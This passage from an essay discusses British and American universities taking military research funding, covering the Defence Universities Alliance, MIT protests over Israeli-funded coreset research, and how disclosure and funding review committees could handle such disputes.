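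British universities have been building closer ties with the defense sector while facing protests about it. The Defence Universities Alliance, announced in July 2026, began with 35 universities. In September, Liberty Investigates and Al Jazeera reported that 13 universities had discussed protests with BAE Systems, the country's largest arms company. Such discussions could be routine safety planning before a careers fair. It would be much more serious if a university told a company which students were protesting or what they had posted online. A university that wants its students to believe the discussions were routine could publish the correspondence with names removed.

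Joining an alliance is also a decision by a university's leaders, so they can't defend it just by citing a professor's freedom to choose a sponsor. They need to argue that working with the military is right for the institution. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made that argument easier in Europe, where countries can point to a nearby war of aggression and a need to defend themselves. The argument is much stronger for research that serves a country's own defense, or Ukraine's, than for a contract with whichever foreign ministry is offering money. The fight over Kassel's civil clause involved the same disagreement over what research for peace requires.

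### Objecting to one government or to all military money

MIT's campaigners mostly objected to the Israeli government's conduct. Their 2025 letter said that taking money from the Israeli military would be wrong even for research on climate or Alzheimer's disease, so showing them that coresets are harmless mathematics would not have ended the dispute. Their main demand also would not have affected MIT's DoD-funded research, even though DoD supports Israel's military. Responsible Statecraft, however, reports growing criticism of DoD research spending from students and faculty.

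A researcher with a DARPA grant should find out what the protesters object to. A narrower project or a promise to turn down certain follow-on work may satisfy someone who objects to a particular weapon. Someone who objects to a war may only be satisfied if the researcher gives up the funding, at least until the war ends or the government changes. A pacifist will object to the grant in peacetime too. Offering to switch from an Israeli sponsor to an American one would satisfy some of MIT's protesters and seem absurd to others.

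### What disclosure and review can settle

Disclosure can settle questions of fact. If MIT had published the coreset contract, including the sponsor, funding source and description of the work, nobody would have needed to argue about who was paying. Publishing proposals alongside papers would expose cases like the one in Illinois. It would also make individual researchers easier to single out, which is a serious drawback after what happened to Rus. A university could reduce that risk by listing projects by department and having a central office answer questions, though in a small department everyone would know whose project it was.

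Reviewing funding before accepting it helps because refusing a contract is much easier than breaking one. MIT already does this for some foreign projects, including projects with Saudi Arabia and China. Its *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* (2024) includes questions about whether a foreign project could threaten US national security or lead to human rights violations. A 2022 MIT report on China recommended avoiding work that might help foreign governments abuse "their own citizens", a standard that wouldn't obviously cover people in Gaza. Asking the same questions about every foreign military would at least answer the complaint that MIT treats Israel differently.

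A committee could require applicants to name the customer, explain what the customer wants and say what would make them stop the work. It cannot settle whether a war is just, or whether publishing a theorem makes its author complicit in a later strike. Its members would disagree on these questions as other people do, and a majority vote would not persuade the minority.

It would also have to review projects more than once. The coreset grant began in July 2020, more than three years before the war in Gaza, so a review at the start couldn't have taken the war into account. The grant's authorized total then rose from $100,000 to $300,000 in $100,000 steps, and each increase was a chance to ask whether to continue. A professor who might want to leave a project can ask for funding in yearly stages like these.
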